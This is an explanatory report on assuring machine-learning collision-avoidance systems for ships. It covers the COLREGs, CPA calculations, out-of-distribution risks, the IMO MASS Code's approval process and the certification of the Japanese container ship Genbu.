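# Assuring machine-learning collision avoidance on ships

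## How ships avoid collisions and where machine learning enters

Collision avoidance at sea means noticing other vessels, working out whether any will come dangerously close, and changing course or speed in time. On a conventional merchant ship, a qualified officer on the bridge does this with the help of a lookout, radar and radio. Equipment makers now offer systems that take over parts of this work. Some recognise ships in camera images, some propose an avoiding turn, and some carry out the turn themselves. Several use machine learning, meaning engineers derive part of the system's behaviour from data instead of writing it as instructions. Assurance means gathering enough evidence, before and during service, to justify relying on such a system.

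### The officer's task and the rules

The international watchkeeping code, which the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reproduces, sets out how an officer avoids collisions in clear weather. The officer takes frequent compass bearings of approaching ships to detect a risk of collision early, takes early and positive action under the collision regulations, and then checks that the action is working. This depends on a lookout who has no other duty that could interfere. In daylight the officer may be the only lookout after assessing weather, visibility and traffic, provided help can come to the bridge at once. The officer must also know the limits of the electronic aids on board and call the master when the movements of other ships cause concern.

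Every vessel must follow the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted them on 20 October 1972, and they took effect on 15 July 1977, according to IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*. The table summarizes the rules that matter most for automated collision avoidance, using the text in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*.

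| Rule | Duty | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Responsibility | Follow the rules and the ordinary practice of seamen; depart from the rules where immediate danger makes that necessary | When that moment arrives |
| 5 Lookout | Watch at all times by sight, hearing and all available means | Which means are "appropriate" |
| 6 Safe speed | Keep a speed that allows effective avoiding action, given visibility, traffic, stopping distance, sea state and the limits of radar | Any figure in knots |
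| 7 Risk of collision | Assume a risk in case of doubt, or if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change | How much change is appreciable |
| 8 Avoiding action | Act "in ample time", with a change large enough for the other vessel to notice; pass at a safe distance | Minutes, degrees and miles |
| 13 Overtaking | When coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other vessel's beam (the line straight out from its side), keep clear until past | Which way to turn |
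| 14 Head-on | Both vessels turn to starboard (right) | How close to opposite the courses must be |
| 15 Crossing | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead | When a crossing involves risk |
| 16 Give-way vessel | Take "early and substantial" action | Both adjectives |
| 17 Stand-on vessel | Keep course and speed; may act once the other is clearly failing to give way; must act when the other alone can no longer prevent a collision | When either point comes |
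| 19 Restricted visibility | Proceed at a safe speed; after detecting a vessel by radar alone, judge the risk and act in ample time | How poor visibility must be |

In a crossing, the give-way vessel must manoeuvre while the stand-on vessel at first holds its course and speed. In fog, when neither ship can see the other, Rule 19 instead requires both to take avoiding action.

### CPA, TCPA and a worked crossing

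Two numbers summarise most encounters. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two vessels will reach if both keep course and speed, and TCPA is the time left until then. Let **r** be the position of the other vessel relative to own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to own ship. Then

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \text{CPA} = |\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\text{TCPA}|.$$

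A negative TCPA means that the vessels are already drawing apart.

In this example, own ship starts at the origin and heads north at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). The other vessel, which navigators call the target, starts 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it and heads west at 15 knots. So **r** = (4, 4) and **v** = (−15, 0) − (0, 15) = (−15, −15), which gives **r**·**v** = −120 and |**v**|² = 450. TCPA is 120/450 of an hour, or 16 minutes. At that time **r** + **v** TCPA = (0, 0), so CPA is zero, and both ships reach the point 4 nautical miles north of where own ship started. The target stays on a bearing of 045 degrees throughout, which is the warning sign in Rule 7. It is on own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way.

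The example also shows why action should be "early and substantial". If own ship immediately turns 45 degrees to starboard and holds its speed, CPA grows to about 2.2 miles (ignoring the time the turn takes) and own ship passes behind the target. If it makes the same turn eight minutes later, CPA is only 1.1 miles, and reaching 2 miles at that stage would take a full 90-degree turn. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (Porathe, 2019) quotes a guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body, that recommends a CPA of 2 miles in the open sea and 1 mile in restricted waters. The late 45-degree turn would therefore meet the guideline in restricted waters but not in the open sea.

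Both formulas treat ships as points on straight lines. Real ships have length, so the watchkeeping code warns that a risk may exist even when the bearing is visibly changing, particularly close to a very large ship or a tow. No one can calculate what the other ship's crew intends, either. If the target is going to turn for a port entrance in five minutes, the 16-minute forecast is already wrong.

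### Turning "ample time" into a number

The COLREGs are hard to program because they use adjectives where software needs numerical thresholds. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs* says this is because the rules were written for human operators and contain few numbers.

Designers therefore have to quantify the rules themselves before an algorithm can execute them, according to *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019). The right values also depend on the surroundings. Avoiding a collision may be fairly simple when two ships are alone on the high seas, but in the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, Porathe notes, turning away from one ship can create a close-quarters situation with the next, and so on in an unpredictable chain.

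One remedy Porathe considers is to study recordings from AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. A designer could use them to infer how much room navigators keep in a particular area, and so what counts as early action there. But recorded traffic reflects local habits as well as seamanship. An officer of a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that his ship kept out of the way of everything that moved, because it was so fast and manoeuvrable. A threshold fitted to that ferry's tracks would build in a custom that is not in the COLREGs and that navigators new to the area would not expect.

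Rule 19 is harder to handle because the system must first determine which set of rules applies. The test is whether one vessel can observe the other visually, so better sensors do not settle the question. An automated ship in clear air may be approaching a vessel hidden in a fog bank. In the 16-minute crossing, a system that missed the fog bank would predict that the target would hold its course while the target's officer was preparing to turn.

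Porathe thinks the figures should not be written into the COLREGs, because the text would become very long, would still miss cases, and would lose the generality that courts need. In *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022) surveyed licensed deck officers, who leaned the same way, and concluded that the rules should stay unquantified, with minor amendments to some terms. A survey of officers' preferences cannot show which approach would prevent more collisions.

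Designers therefore build their own numerical thresholds into each system. The planner in *VORRT-COLREGs* (2021) checks any target that comes within a fixed distance, and assumes a risk of collision if the CPA is below that same distance. Other researchers write the rules as logical formulas with explicit time limits, as in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025). Two systems can each comply with the rules as their designers interpret them and still turn at different times.

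### From sensor to rudder

An automated system does the officer's work in a sequence of steps: sensing, fusion, prediction, planning and control. Makers do not always publish their methods, so this account describes common engineering practice, and a given product may work differently.

Sensing uses radar, AIS, cameras and sometimes laser scanners, plus satellite positioning (GNSS) for own ship's location. Conventional signal processing handles radar echoes and AIS messages. Products most commonly use machine learning, usually a neural network, to recognise ships in camera images. Fusion then merges the reports into one track per vessel. In the worked crossing, a radar echo at 5.7 miles, an AIS message and a camera detection on bearing 045 should become a single target. Fusion usually uses conventional statistical filters that weight each measurement by its expected error.

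Most systems predict a ship's movement by extending its track in a straight line at constant speed, the same assumption used to calculate the closest point of approach (CPA). Learned forecasts of ship movements exist, but mainly in research.

The planner chooses the manoeuvre, and many planners use no machine learning. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes one example. For every target whose CPA and TCPA fall below set thresholds, the program computes which velocities of own ship would lead to a collision if the target kept its course and speed, such as 15 knots due north in the paper's worked crossing. It enlarges this forbidden region to allow for errors in the target's measured position and velocity, and uses the COLREGs to decide which side to pass on. It then picks the permitted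 velocity closest to the ship's intended velocity, or commands a stop if none is permitted. The evidence for the method comes from simulation.

According to the same paper, planners that repeatedly optimise a predicted path need more computing power as traffic grows, while learned planners need large amounts of training data and are hard to inspect. These judgements come from engineers proposing an alternative, but the difficulty of inspection matters for approval because an assessor can read the thresholds and constraints in Patil's planner, whereas a trained network has no equivalent list.

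Control, the last step, converts the chosen course and speed into rudder and engine commands, normally by conventional feedback, as in autopilots. Route optimisation, a level above these steps, uses weather forecasts to choose waypoints and speeds hours or days ahead. The route search is usually conventional, but it may use fuel consumption estimates from a learned model.

A conventional planner does not protect a ship from errors in a learned camera system. If the network misses a fishing boat that radar and AIS have also missed, the planner will compute an otherwise lawful course through it.

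### Learning from examples and from trial

Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answers, such as harbour images on which people have drawn a box around every vessel. A neural network, in effect a formula with very many adjustable values, produces its own boxes. A training procedure repeatedly compares these with the human-drawn boxes and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference. Engineers then measure the network's errors on images held back from training. Their score is an average over images of the kind they collected.

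Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. A program, the agent, steers a simulated ship and receives a numerical reward at each step: perhaps a little for progress, a large penalty for a collision, a smaller one for breaking a rule. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its mapping from situations to commands, so as to raise the expected total

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

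where *r* with the subscript *t* is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number just below one, makes distant rewards count for less. The designer's choices enter through the reward and through the encounters in the simulator. In *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023) an agent practised head-on encounters with ships that followed real AIS tracks. The designers of *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) instead let the other ships move in straight lines, without any randomness.

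An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a learned system was trained on, so the system's test results are little evidence of how it will handle that input. For a camera network, it might be an unfamiliar type of boat in low sun. For a policy trained only on encounters with ships holding straight courses, it might be the target ship in the worked crossing turning because the other vessel has not given way, as Rule 17 permits. The network still returns an answer, which may look no different from a good one. A conventional program can also meet a case its designers never considered, but they can at least read its assumptions in the code.

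### Who is relying on the system

The consequences of a system's error depend on whether an officer controls the ship's response. An advisory aid displays a warning or proposes a turn, and the officer decides what to do. If the aid misses a vessel, the officer may still spot it, provided that the aid has not led the officer to keep watch less carefully.

A supervised system that steers carries out its commands unless somebody intervenes. Porathe reports that the autopilot on Norway's coastal express ships already follows a planned track for most of the inshore route from Bergen to Kirkenes, making turns without requiring acknowledgement, while an officer stays on the bridge to deal with other traffic. Automated collision avoidance takes over that task too, leaving the officer to notice when the system is going wrong. In the 16-minute crossing, waiting to see whether the system will turn reduces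 the time the officer has left to turn manually.

When nobody is on the bridge, no one aboard is in place to make that correction. Someone may be watching from a remote operations centre, ashore or on another ship, or an officer may be asleep below and on call. The system then has to detect when it is outside its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to work safely), and the ship needs a predefined fallback state that keeps the risk tolerable.

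IMO's older classification of maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) has four degrees: automated processes and decision support, remote control with seafarers on board, remote control without them, and full autonomy (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*). It does not make the distinctions above, so an advisory display and a system that steers under an officer's supervision can both belong to the lowest degree, although they need very different evidence.

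### Why ordinary voyages prove little

The usual safety argument for automation starts from human error. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that it causes 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. These estimates leave out the encounters that officers resolved safely, so they don't provide a human failure rate to compare with a machine's.

Individual ships also rarely have serious encounters. Porathe reports that in 2015 the traffic service asked vessels to alter their planned route 623 times in the busy, narrow waters around Brevik in southern Norway. That is fewer than two requests a day across all traffic, and many of them may not have involved any danger of collision.

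A record of safe voyages must be very long to show that a system rarely fails. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of serious encounters, its chance of getting through *n* independent ones without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, one needs about 3/*p* encounters with no failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means 30,000 encounters. A ship that met one serious encounter a week would need almost 580 years to collect them, and the calculation assumes that the software never changes and that the encounters are representative of future ones. A fleet could collect them faster, but thousands of easy crossings in clear weather would add almost no evidence about how the system handles fog or a ship that turns the wrong way. Developers therefore construct difficult encounters in simulators, where they can run thousands in a day. The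 strength of that evidence depends on how faithful the simulator is and on who chose the encounters.

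## The international code for autonomous ships

The flag administration, the maritime authority of the country whose flag a ship flies, decides whether the evidence from simulators, trials and voyages is good enough for an automated merchant ship to sail. Since 1 July 2026 these authorities have had a common text to work from, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which the Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The code is not binding. Its provisions mostly use "should", and the resolution only invites governments to give effect to them.

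The code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, but not to high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. A flag administration uses it when existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for a ship's automated functions. A ship is a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do; more automation alone does not make it one. The provisions apply function by function, even with a full crew on board. The code's definition of a "control action" includes acquiring and analysing information as well as deciding and acting. On a literal reading, the code could therefore cover a camera system that recognises ships but does not control the rudder. The flag administration has to settle such cases.

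### Five steps to a certificate

The code calls the party seeking approval, such as an owner or a shipyard, the submitter. The submitter works through five steps with the flag administration.

| Step | What the submitter provides | What the step settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, first design documents, high-level risk assessment | A first "approval basis": the requirements the ship will have to meet |
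| 2. Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and machines, analysis of departures from existing rules, verification and validation plan | Performance criteria that tests can check |
| 3. Testing, simulation and other methods | Procedures before each test and reports after it | Whether the systems and the ship perform as the plan requires |
| 4. Final approval | Final design documents, the argument that the ship is as safe as the rules demand, proposed surveys | The certificate and any operating restrictions |
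| 5. Operation | New documents whenever the concept of operations changes | Which parts of the risk assessment to repeat |

The steps may overlap, and the approval basis will probably change substantially during the process. The process covers the whole ship, so type approval of a collision-avoidance product can supply evidence for step 3 but cannot replace approval of the ship.

At the end of the approval process, the flag administration, or an organisation acting for it (usually a classification society), issues a MASS Safety Certificate. An attached record lists the automated functions, operating limits, fallback states and any authorised departures from existing rules. A remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the administration may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval. The ship's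 certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new administration should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies.

The code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, such as software updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of a system. Retraining a neural network does not clearly fit this example, because it can change which boats a camera system recognises while the program stays compatible, secure and stable. The list of examples is open-ended, so retraining could still count as a major modification, and any software change should prompt a re-evaluation of the concept of operations. But the code does not specify whether a retrained network needs new tests.

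The flag administration can let a ship start operating before it has passed its full-scale test by issuing a provisional certificate during step 3. By then, the individual systems must have passed their own tests, and the administration must have accepted any simulation results and approved the updated design documents. The administration also fixes the period and area of the trial. During testing, the ship should have extra protection, such as a mode of operation different from the one in the final design. For example, a crew could stand watch on a ship designed to sail without one.

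IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records uncertainty before adoption about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The adopted text gives the task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state's government. Its paragraphs on provisional certificates give no role to the coastal state, in whose waters the trial takes place. They also leave the distinction between trial and service unclear, because a ship with a provisional certificate is in operation before its full-scale testing.

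### Risk assessment and the test plan

The submitter can assess risk for the whole ship or for each function, provided it considers how one function affects the others. The methods IMO refers to include STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. The assessment should cover random, systematic and systemic hazards. The code defines a systematic failure as one that follows from inadequate work processes. A systemic failure comes from flaws in a system's structure, such as unforeseen interactions between parts that each work correctly. If a camera's neural network misses a kind of boat that was absent from its training images, no component has broken. An assessor could trace the miss to poor data collection and treat it as a systematic failure, but the code does not make that connection.

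Designers should eliminate hazards where they can and mitigate the rest. Mitigation has to cover both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Fog, for example, can blind every camera on the ship together, so a second camera adds little protection against it. The code therefore calls for independent layers of mitigation, including fallback states, with more layers where the risk is greater.

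The verification and validation plan turns the assessment into tests. Verification checks a system against its technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation checks that the ship and its systems work safely in real operations, including abnormal and adverse conditions. Under the code's annex 1, the plan should consider:

- the high-risk functions and components that the risk assessment has identified;
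- boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints;
- the cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components;
- "incorrect and unexpected inputs and input sequences and timing";
- how systems react to faults and failures;
- fail-safe modes and fallback states;
- the procedures for the tests, and any hazards that testing itself could introduce.

The item on unexpected inputs comes closest to the out-of-distribution problem. Someone testing conventional software might feed it a corrupted AIS message, or two radar reports in the wrong order. A foggy camera image is harder to classify as unexpected, because it correctly shows what is in front of the lens and its format is normal. The code does not specify how to find such inputs or how many to test.

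Annex 1 recommends model tests or simulation before the full-scale test, but simulation should not replace full-scale testing. This is sensible because a simulator may overstate how well the system performs. But evidence about rare encounters will still come mostly from simulation, and the code sets no criterion for how closely the simulator must match the real ship, its sensors or the behaviour of other vessels.

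### When fog blinds the cameras

The code uses several layers to describe a ship's limits and what happens beyond them. The base document, the concept of operations, describes the ship, its tasks and the role of people. It draws on the operational envelope (OE), which sets out what the ship as a whole can safely do. Within the OE, each automated system has its own operational design domain (ODD).

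An imaginary coastal cargo ship navigates autonomously with cameras, radar and AIS. The figures are invented, since the code leaves them to the submitter. The camera system's ODD requires visibility of at least 2 nautical miles. The OE allows the ship to continue without cameras at up to 8 knots, as long as the radar works and no more than three ships are within 6 miles.

Fog now cuts visibility to half a mile. The camera system has left its ODD, and under the code it should be able to detect this. If the system is critical to the ship's operation, the crew or the remote operators should also receive an alert. The ship slows to 8 knots and continues using radar and AIS. This is a degraded state because one system has left its ODD while the ship remains inside its OE.

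Then two ferries and a group of fishing boats appear within 6 miles. The traffic now exceeds the limit, so the ship has left its OE and should enter a predefined fallback state. For this ship, that might mean slowing to the lowest speed at which it still steers while the master takes control, although the right manoeuvre depends on the place and the traffic. The fallback response should avoid harm to other ships and the environment and not create an intolerable risk. The submitter has to define this response in advance in a form that people can test. The ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, depending on the risk assessment.

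If a current carries the slow-moving ship towards a shoal and the fallback response cannot keep it clear, the ship has gone beyond its fallback state. The crew or system then follows a contingency plan, which might involve dropping the anchor. The code uses a separate term, "unsafe state", for a system that is outside the OE but not in a fallback state.

This sequence depends on the first detection. In fog, a neural network may report an empty sea with no sign of a fault. If nothing else measures visibility, the ship keeps its speed, no alert sounds, and none of the later protections is triggered. The navigation system may also keep applying the ordinary crossing rules when it should switch to Rule 19. The code requires the ability to detect an ODD exit but does not specify how reliable that detection must be.

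The code's wording also leaves room for dispute. Because the OE includes "reasonably foreseeable degraded states", a submitter who writes a broad envelope reduces the occasions on which the ship must fall back. An administration has to check that the ship is safe at those wider limits. One paragraph on fault tolerance also uses "fallback state" for continued operation at reduced performance, which elsewhere in the code could be a degraded state. People drafting alarms and procedures need to know which is meant, because only a fallback state triggers the predefined response.

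### Software, navigation, override and logs

Chapter 10 sets principles for software. Each program should have an explicit operational design domain, and nobody should use it outside the concept of operations. Testing should continue throughout its life. Developers and operators should keep it auditable and traceable to themselves. It should also be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes, which is a demanding standard for a neural network if it means giving reasons for each output. The next sentence of the code suggests an easier standard, that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, supported by auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A developer with good records of training data and tests could meet that standard without being able to explain why the network missed a particular boat.

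The chapter also has one sentence on preventing "unintended bias", but doesn't define the term. For a camera lookout, the most useful interpretation would be to check whether it misses some kinds of vessel more often than others. Administrations may apply these principles through software quality standards. IMO lists several, but none of their titles mentions machine learning.

Chapter 16 divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution. If a ship automates any one of these, the requirements for that part apply. The master must approve a voyage plan before the system uses it. The system should continuously monitor its surroundings and predict how the situation will develop. Avoiding action must follow the COLREGs, be timely, be based on an assessment of the risk, and not lead to another situation with intolerable risk.

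"Timely" raises the same difficulty as "ample time" in the collision regulations. In the earlier crossing example, waiting eight minutes to turn halved the passing distance. An assessor cannot tell from paragraph 16.4.3 whether the later turn is acceptable, so the performance criteria in step 2 have to set the limit.

The override provision is more concrete. People must be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of that system. If the navigation system fails, the ship should have another way to operate safely. An inspector can test all of this without knowing whether the system contains a neural network.

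The code requires logs to be stored for at least 30 days. They should allow investigators to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions where applicable, and the voyage data recorder requirements of SOLAS apply to every MASS. The code again leaves "appropriate detail" for the parties to interpret. To find out why a learned camera system missed a vessel, an investigator would need the original images and the exact version of the network, but the code doesn't mention either by name. A company that wants to learn from near misses may need to keep data for much longer than 30 days.

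### A human master, always ready

A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Only one master may be responsible for a ship at a time, although command can pass between several masters during a voyage. The chapter on manning does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for.

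Under paragraph 8.7 of the code, crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it and check its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it. They should also "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. The design should give them "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control.

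These provisions make a person part of the safety case for every ship under the code. They are hard to reconcile with leaving the bridge unattended while the officer sleeps, unless the system can warn the officer early enough to wake, reach the bridge and understand the traffic. If the target in the crossing example turns unexpectedly with four minutes left, the officer has at most those four minutes to respond, however good the display is. The code requires operators to take part in validation in real-case scenarios, where an administration could measure takeovers, but it sets no maximum takeover time or required success rate. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can stay prepared through long, quiet watches.

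Delegations disagreed about how much of the draft was ready for adoption. According to IMO, the Cook Islands thought it took too little account of the human element and asked how seafarers, especially from developing countries, would move to other work. Saudi Arabia proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction, but the committee postponed them to the trial period after adoption. Another delegation objected that there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as directly associated with the ship's bridge. The adopted code leaves that decision to each administration.

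### A safety standard without a number

The MASS Code's central benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The evaluation criteria should combine the code's own requirements with the risk assessment, and the submitter must agree them with the flag administration. The code sets no maximum failure rate, minimum detection range, minimum passing distance or required number of test encounters. Its sample limit on traffic uses a placeholder for the number, "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles". The code also contains no test specific to machine learning. IMO's public announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), presents the code as support for "AI-enabled" ships, but the code is technology neutral.

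The benchmark is also hard to quantify without a human failure rate for comparison. Suppose that one administration accepts one failure in 1,000 serious encounters and another accepts one in 10,000. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the second would need ten times as many failure-free test encounters as the first. Both could be following the code, and a third country receiving the two ships in its ports could not tell from the certificate form which ship had passed the stricter test.

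The code requires a submitter to write down the limits of each learned component, explain how the ship will detect when those limits are exceeded, and show what happens next. An administration can refuse approval if these explanations are poor. The code is therefore strongest on documents, responsibilities and system design, and weakest on how much evidence is enough.

### The argument over goal-based rules

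IMO describes the code as goal-based, although according to its report the first two parts are prescriptive and only the third, which includes navigation, sets goals and functional requirements. Many of the prescriptions are also principles, so the same dispute applies to them.

In remarks published by IMO, Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defends the code as a way to enable innovation while keeping safety, accountability and the human element at the centre. The classification society DNV, in *IMO MSC 111*, also welcomes a goal-based code as a step towards keeping regulation in pace with technology. The practical case for this approach is that a rule written around today's cameras could block a better sensor, or reward a developer for passing a fixed set of test images. Views recorded at the committee session included a warning against unintended regulatory barriers while experience is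 still developing.

The most serious practical objection the committee heard was that many developing countries lack the technical expertise, regulatory preparation and institutions to oversee these ships. Under a goal-based code, their administrations would have to judge the submitter's risk assessment, simulator and test plan, which is harder than applying a table of limits. They could hire outside experts, but would still need to recognize when the experts' answer is inadequate.

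*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal commentary from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, argues that several of the code's principles do not apply in practice. It notes, citing the draft sent to the working group, that the code essentially requires consideration of remote operations centres whether functions are autonomous or remotely operated. The adopted wording weakens this point because several of the same paragraphs refer to "any" associated centre. The commentary also questions how a code from a technical committee relates to the law of the sea, which the code itself requires ships to follow.

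Porathe's case for leaving numbers out of the COLREGs, described earlier, does not fully justify the code's goal-based approach. Under the COLREGs, an officer interprets "ample time" during an encounter, and a court can review that judgement afterwards. But an administration approving software under the code must decide before the encounter happens, and the software will then apply the same thresholds on every voyage. Broad goals are reasonable in the international code, but somebody has to publish specific numbers and test methods if approvals are to be comparable.

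### The road to a binding code

Progress has been slower than IMO planned. Its committees began reviewing the existing rules for autonomous ships in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported that IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. IMO adopted the voluntary code in May 2026, and the mandatory one is now due four years later than planned.

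IMO currently plans to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The code would become binding through a new chapter XVI of SOLAS. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target. IMO's revised road map includes a later check on whether the code is mature enough, and the date may change as a result.

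Before then, during an experience-building phase, governments and industry will report how the voluntary code works in practice. The road map provides for data collection, analysis and a series of summary reports while the binding text is being drafted. In May 2026 the committee agreed to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss the framework. The committee invited proposals for its next session, MSC 112, in December 2026. As of early October 2026, it has not decided what ships will have to record.

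IMO has several proposals to consider. Japan suggested a standard feedback form with three categories of response. The Republic of Korea proposed a three-stage process like the one for ships' ballast water. One Sea, an industry association, asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. The draft instructions for December include choosing the data fields and specifying a shared repository. The phase's usefulness for assurance will depend on those choices. Counts of accident-free voyages would add little, for the reasons already given. The drafters could derive a threshold from records of takeovers, missed vessels, ODD exits and fallback responses, together with the number of serious encounters in which these could have occurred.

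### Marine equipment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mostly leaves marine equipment to existing maritime law. The Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment, including radar, for which international instruments require flag-state approval. The Act lists this Directive in Section B of its Annex I, so most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply directly to that equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data governance, human oversight and robustness, into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards under the Directive.

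## Certifying the container ship Genbu

Japan's safety standard for autonomous ships took effect in June 2025, thirteen months before the MASS Code. The coastal container ship Genbu passed the new inspection in January 2026. Genbu is a good example of what approving automated collision avoidance involves because Japanese officials and engineers have since described the process in some detail, although most of the test results remain unpublished.

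Genbu is 134.9 metres long, carries about 700 standard containers, and sails from Kobe to Tokyo by way of Osaka, Nagoya, Shimizu and Yokohama. It belongs to MEGURI2040, a programme that the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, launched in February 2020 to ease crew shortages and reduce accidents caused by human error. In the first stage, six ships made demonstration voyages in early 2022, including one voyage of about 750 kilometres. The second stage aimed to put four ships into commercial service, and Genbu is the only one designed from the start to be autonomous. According to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026), the classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (ClassNK) certified the ship on 26 January 2026. It passed the transport ministry's inspection two days later and entered regular service on 30 January.

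### What AUTO-Nav2(All) means

A class notation is a code in a ship's classification record that describes its equipment or permitted use. Genbu's is AUTO-Nav2(All). "Nav" stands for navigation, "2" for conditional autonomy with a person monitoring the system, and "All" for every phase of a voyage from berth to berth (ClassNK, 2026). Yamada (2026) describes the scale's three levels in *Overview of Inspections Conducted by ClassNK in the MEGURI2040*. At level 1 the system supports people who make the decisions, and at level 3 it basically needs no human intervention, although a person can always override it.

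The Nippon Foundation describes the same ship as equivalent to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, meaning it operates without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The foundation says it borrowed the car scale for convenience while the IMO discusses definitions for ships. This label and the class notation give different impressions of what the crew has to do, and the notation is the better guide to what ClassNK approved. In NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies*, project director Satoru Kuwahara says that the system can run a ship without people aboard when conditions permit, but that his team did not design it for hands-off use all day and all year. People can step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes less stable.

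A similar caveat applies to the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto, which entered service seven weeks before Genbu. In its announcement, *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), MLIT notes that for now the crew stays aboard at all times, answers the radio, and watches for lights and shapes. Shapes are the black balls, cones and other signals that vessels hoist by day to show, for example, that they are trawling or cannot manoeuvre.

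### From design documents to sea trials

The national standard appears in *自動運航船の安全基準・検査方法* (2025), compiled by the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT). It covers systems that perceive, decide and steer without the crew approving each step. A system that needs an officer's approval before every turn is excluded, so the standard's scope is clearer than the MASS Code's.

The system must plan avoidance routes that follow the collision regulations and display each route with the reasons for it. The crew must be able to override it at any time. The owner has to show through a risk assessment that the ship's operating limits are appropriate. The hazards to consider include failing to detect another ship or bad weather, failing to notice that a sensor has degraded, and a supervisor who responds late because of sleep or illness. The Japanese standard therefore at least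 requires the assessor to consider the failure that disabled every later protection in the fog example above, an undetected loss of camera performance.

*Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Midorikawa, 2026) describes the four steps of the ministry's inspection. The ministry first examines the design documents and simulation results, then the equipment before installation, then the system aboard. It then issues a certificate for an "initial MASS", on which people must take part in every task the system performs. The ship sails under that certificate until it passes the fourth step, an operational survey at sea. According to NYK, the crew can then operate the system without its developers aboard. Olympia Dream Seto received its initial certificate in July 2025 and passed the operational survey in December 2025.

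ClassNK ran its own review alongside. *Guidelines for Automated/Autonomous Operation on ships* (2020) contains the first version of its rules, which apply to the system as a whole. For individual functions that existing regulations do not cover, ClassNK uses a separate procedure called technology qualification. Before testing, the applicant defines what the function is for, then identifies what is new about it and how it could fail, and uses this to plan the tests and their criteria. The ship's review then continues through factory tests, onboard tests and a sea trial, all with a ClassNK surveyor present.

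Each qualification has its own plan, so "qualified" does not mean a fixed level of performance. A reader would need the plan and the test report to know how well a component had to perform.

### Testing the avoidance planner

ClassNK qualified the planner Advanced Routing Simulation and Planning (ARS), from Japan Marine Science, a company in the NYK shipping group. ARS predicts the movements of its own ship and surrounding vessels, then plans how to avoid collisions and groundings. ClassNK evaluated its novelty, assessed the risks, ran simulation tests and validated the result. It concluded that ARS is as safe as technologies designed under existing regulations. The announcement does not include pass criteria, the number of tests or the number of failures.

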